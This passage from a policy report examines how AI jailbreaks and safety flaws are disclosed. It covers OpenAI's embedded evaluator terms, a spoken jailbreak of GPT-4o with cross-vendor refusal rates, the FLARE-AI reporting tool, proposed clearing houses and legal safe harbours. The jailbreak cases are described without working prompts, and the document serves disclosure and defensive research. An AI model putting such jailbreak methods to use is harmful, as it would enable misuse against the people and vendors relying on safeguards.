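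Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, due to start in early December, of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI receives the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". Transluce otherwise controls the text, and can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation gets the unredacted version.

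Transluce's staff could come across a jailbreak even though they will not be looking for one. If it affected only an internal model, they could not publish the result, because the agreement excludes such models. The policy's 60-day limit would not apply, since it covers only publicly available systems. If the jailbreak also worked on a released model, they could report on that model, subject to redactions. Transluce does not make clear in its account of the terms whether they could warn another company whose model had the same weakness.

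Apollo Research has also published some of its terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, and it calls this right essential to the project in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). These terms are better than those METR (2026) had when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR worked under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its whole post.

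They are still looser than what many evaluators want. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for a time limit on the redaction process and for redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. "Other non-public information" is a much wider category, because it could include almost anything an assessor learns inside the company.

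*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a jailbreak with a known remedy, but if there is none, publication could wait indefinitely unless the agreement sets a date. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI responded to complaints about the assessors' limited access by pointing out that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its details, so Transluce could still ask to apply its own 60-day limit to whatever it finds in released models.

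## Proposals for a shared reporting centre and legal protection

Transluce generally notifies every developer affected by a serious flaw, but many researchers tell only one, and the flaw may then remain in other companies' models. A possible example is *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*, in which Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024) found a way to jailbreak OpenAI's model by speaking to it, and released their code and data. They tested no other company's model. They told OpenAI before publication and do not mention telling anyone else.

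*AHELM* (2025), a benchmark for models that accept audio, later evaluated systems from three developers using a safety test drawn from that work.

| Developer | Systems | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Three audio models | 96.7% to 99.4% |
| OpenAI | Three speech recognisers, each paired with GPT-4o | 97.8% to 98.9% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3% |
| Google | Eight other Gemini models | 25.0% to 51.1% |
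| Alibaba | Two open-weight Qwen models | 46.7% and 51.1% |

AHELM conjectures that OpenAI fixed the flaw after the 2024 paper, but the results fit other explanations. The paired systems turned speech into text before passing it to GPT-4o, yet they refused about as often as the audio models, so OpenAI may have made GPT-4o stricter in general without repairing its voice mode. The one example AHELM prints is a plain forbidden question with no jailbreak, so the test may partly measure how each model treats such questions. A model that does not refuse may also give a harmless answer, so the jailbreak did not necessarily work on the 46.7% of requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted.

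Google could have read the 2024 paper without a private notice, but its next models show little sign that it did. The May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 51.1% of the requests, and the September version refused 26.1%. The AHELM team ran its tests between February and June 2025, so the figures may not describe current models.

Notifying a dozen organisations could also take a researcher a day or more of filling in forms, according to an estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

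### A standard report and a coordination centre

In March 2025, Shayne Longpre, Ruth Appel and 32 co-authors proposed a system built around a standard report form. The form includes the details needed to reproduce a flaw and tags that help the recipient decide what to fix first.

Under Longpre and Appel's proposals, vendors would publish rules of engagement for testers and promise not to take legal action without evidence that a tester had broken them. People could report flaws anonymously and stay in contact while the vendor reproduced and fixed them, which a plain email address does not allow. Vendors would also consider extending their bounties from security flaws to safety and trustworthiness flaws, which would probably include most jailbreaks of image generators.

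A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who could act on it, which could include suppliers of training data, model developers, sites that host models, app makers and government agencies. The public would hear later, and for sensitive flaws the centre would decide how long to wait and help handle requests for more time. A centre is useful because companies often build models into their products without saying so, and no single researcher can find all these companies.

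### How a FLARE-AI report travels

Longpre and a partly different group have since built FLARE-AI, a tool that does some of this (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They first compared 12 existing systems for reporting flaws and incidents. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight had a process for sharing reports with other organisations. The team then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. FLARE-AI requires six fields and offers up to 30.

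Someone whose spoken jailbreak works on several voice assistants would use it roughly like this:

1. The researcher answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual abuse material depicting children.
2. The researcher names the affected models and describes the flaw. Optional fields cover the steps to reproduce it, the evidence and any plans to publish.
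3. FLARE-AI suggests recipients, starting with the developers of the named models. The researcher decides which ones to keep.
4. The researcher downloads the report as a file that other software can read, and can also have FLARE-AI send it.
5. A report sent to CERT/CC enters VINCE, its system for handling cases. Experts review it and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the firms that build on their models.

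According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC can also give the flaw a CVE number, the standard public identifier for software vulnerabilities, and publish a notice about it.

It is less clear which vendors take part. Longpre and colleagues write that users can choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases, and that several of the organisations they worked with have committed to connecting their systems. But when the tool launched on 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues called it a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations, which they did not name. For other organisations, the researcher gets a list of recipients and a file to send by hand. One of the paper's co-authors, Mark Jaycox of Google, had earlier helped explain why the company excludes jailbreaks from its rewards. His involvement suggests some interest at Google, but it does not commit the company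 to accept the reports.

Longpre and colleagues give no figures on use of the form. In tests of whether people could complete it, security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. Their comments led to clearer terms and more "unknown" options. The team leaves the form's effect on the number of reports, and on how quickly vendors act, to future research.

The third question matters most for image and video generators. If the answer is yes, FLARE-AI blocks the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, since sending the evidence could itself be a crime. Some of the child-safety experts consulted had suggested that FLARE-AI also accept a second report with no images or prompts, which would name the affected model and little else. Without that option, the vendor has to learn of the flaw some other way.

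### The proposed clearing house and the vendors' own exchange

After a report is delivered, FLARE-AI leaves most of the work to the recipients. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house with four functions that would do more of this work.

The shared reporting centre would accept reports all year from users and outside researchers, after checking who they are. It would rate each jailbreak on a common scale, and outside specialists would judge whether the models' answers were really dangerous. It would then notify every affected vendor and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and help vendors share defences. After the embargo, it would help researchers publish under their own names and pay them from a fund supported by the vendors. It would also release statistics on how many jailbreaks it had received, how serious they were and how long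 each model's developer took to fix them.

A common rating would address one of the main complaints about vendors' current channels, that each company grades reports in private. However, the clearing house would still depend partly on the companies whose models it judged, because they would contribute to the rating scale and pay the bounties. Publishing the scale and letting researchers appeal to an outside expert would reduce this problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave already ask for both in programmes where vendors grade reports themselves.

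The vendors also have their own exchange, through the Frontier Model Forum. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum's members, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to use it heavily and publish how much they use it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, though outsiders would see little of a private exchange. Even if members used the exchange heavily, it could still leave out developers who don't belong to the Forum.

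| Arrangement | Who can report | Who receives the report | When the public hears | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure Coordination Center | Users and outside researchers | Everyone who could help fix the flaw | After a period the centre sets | Proposed in 2025 |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Recipients the reporter chooses | The reporter decides, or agrees a date with the recipients | Launched as a demo in July 2026 |
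| Clearing house | Users and researchers who pass an identity check | All affected vendors and relevant government bodies | After a limited embargo | Proposed in August 2026 |
| Frontier Model Forum exchange | Member companies | Other members | No public reporting on its use | In operation |

### The risk of storing working jailbreaks

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting flaw reports in one place could attract attackers seeking to exploit the flaws before vendors respond. To reduce this risk, FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports and lets reporters decide who gets a copy. They also plan to give incident databases only the public information and developers the full technical details.

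This protects FLARE-AI's own server, but the recipients still have copies. CERT/CC has to hold a report while it coordinates a response. The clearing house would need to keep even more, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to host shared collections of jailbreaks that vendors can use to train their safety classifiers. They say the hosting should be secure but do not explain how.

Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation holding a report has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. If 12 vendors receive the report, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11.4%. Adding a reporting centre that is as careful as the vendors raises this to about 12.2%. Nearly all the risk to a single report therefore comes from telling the 12 vendors, which a conscientious researcher might do anyway. But a break-in at the centre could expose every unfixed jailbreak in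 its files, while a break-in at one vendor would expose only those reported to that vendor.

CERT/CC has handled unfixed software flaws for decades, so there is precedent for trusting an outside body with them. For hosted models, a jailbreak centre could limit the damage from a leak by deleting the working inputs once every vendor had a fix and keeping only a summary. For open-weight models, it would have to either guard the inputs indefinitely or delete them before everyone who needed them had built a filter.

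### Vendors that ignore the centre

No one is required to act on a FLARE-AI report. The tool is designed to send some reports to vendors' official email addresses, which may be the same ones that researchers already find unresponsive.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that FLARE-AI depends on vendors choosing to engage, but argue that legal liability and regulation give vendors more reason to do so. They also suggest in the same essay that fear of liability makes vendors leave reports unanswered. Both could be true. A vendor that receives a private email may hope that nobody can later prove it knew of the flaw, but ignoring a report offers much less protection if a respected third party has recorded its date. The same record could also make some vendors reluctant to join.

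Publishing statistics on repair times would lead customers to press vendors for faster fixes. If a vendor refused to cooperate, the centre would still know when it had sent each report. But it would have to test the model itself to find out whether the vendor had fixed the jailbreak, which would take staff and money.

More reports could also make vendors less responsive. Some security researchers consulted by Longpre and colleagues warned that a reporting system could fill up with reports of the same flaw that differ only in the wording of a prompt. They suggested software that compares reports by meaning. Expert review before a report goes out, as at CERT/CC, would also help, but it takes longer. Longpre and colleagues add that small developers may struggle to connect their systems to the tool, although they may need outside reports most.

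The US government is trying something similar for ordinary vulnerabilities with an AI-powered clearing house called Gold Eagle. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts consider the government's promises overblown but think the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. A jailbreak centre would be worth having even if it only helped with that decision, because vendors now rank reports by different private standards.

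### Deadlines without legal power

Longpre and Appel want their centre to set disclosure periods, but no existing body has the authority to impose one on AI vendors. CERT/CC manages without such authority in software. Under its 45-day rule, it tells vendors when it intends to publish but does not oblige them to repair anything. A jailbreak centre could adopt a similar rule as soon as it opened.

The rule would have little force if the researcher has signed an NDA with a vendor, because the centre may never see the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore ask vendors to write exceptions into their NDAs for governments and other affected vendors, and to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable wait. An exception for the centre would be just as important.

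Some jailbreaks are too dangerous to publish, such as those that get a model to help with a biological weapon. The vendor would know that the centre would never release the method. The centre could still announce that the flaw existed, when it had told the vendor and whether the vendor had replied. This might embarrass the vendor without helping an attacker.

Governments could eventually make some deadlines binding. Longpre and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act has begun to require reports of serious incidents. They define an incident as an event that has already caused harm or broken a policy, so a jailbreak that a researcher finds in testing may not count. FLARE-AI also does not format reports to a particular regulator's requirements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think a clearing house could give regulators a basis for mandatory repair times, presumably because it would have records of how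 long repairs usually take.

### What the terms of service forbid

A reporting centre is of little use to researchers who are afraid to admit they tested a model. Longpre and Appel point out that vendors' terms may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". A ban on automatic data collection, read broadly, could cover a script that sends hundreds of test prompts and saves the answers, which is how many teams measure an attack success rate. A jailbreak test may also break a vendor's usage rules, even if the researcher reports it promptly.

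Criminal law is a separate concern. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty platform HackerOne, says this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that the company had asked the department for clearer guidance on AI before writing its own framework.

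### HackerOne's safe harbour

HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), a company that adopts the framework promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over the authorised work. Participating companies can display a banner on their HackerOne profile.

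Neither SiliconANGLE nor CyberScoop names a company that had adopted it at launch. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. Researchers should therefore check for the banner and read its terms before relying on the protection.

The safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A researcher who wants to test a jailbreak on five vendors' models needs the same promise from all five. Coverage is less clear for a product built on another company's model. If Microsoft had adopted the framework in 2023 and OpenAI had not, someone like Shane Jones might have had protection for testing Microsoft's image app but not for testing DALL-E 3 directly. The framework also cannot bind a prosecutor or make it lawful to create illegal images.

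Researchers who are allowed to test a model may not be allowed to report what they find to a coordination centre. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's general vulnerability policy tells researchers not to reveal a flaw "to a third party or to the public" without notice from the company, although Anthropic supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. CERT/CC is a third party, so a researcher who wrote to CERT/CC and Anthropic on the same day might breach the policy. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks already lets researchers tell other affected vendors. Extending that permission to coordination centres, and to all kinds of jailbreaks, would remove the conflict.

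### Ten state AI bills

None of the ten state bills on advanced AI models examined in Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) contains a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses such a model. The bills come from seven US states, and four are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut.

This finding concerns people who use AI to test other systems, such as a security tester who asks a chatbot to interpret a network scan. It does not directly concern people who test the chatbot itself. The bills also create no new offences for researchers. They require large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which in most of the bills include cyberattacks involving their models.

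Disclose.io expects California's law and the bills modelled on it to affect researchers indirectly. The harm threshold in these measures is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and no authorised test would come close to it. But developers have to plan for abilities that could in theory lead to such a disaster, which gives them another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking. Disclose.io presents this as an inference and notes that developers were refusing such requests before the bills existed. Jailbreak testers could face a similar problem, because their requests deliberately resemble misuse and a cautious vendor may close their accounts.

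Connecticut's law handles authorisation best. It defines a cyberattack as access that damages data or a system and is either unauthorised or beyond what the owner has allowed. Authorised tests are therefore not part of the risk that developers have to plan for. Disclose.io recommends this wording to other states but says it is not a safe harbour, because a developer in Connecticut may still treat such a test as misuse and block it.
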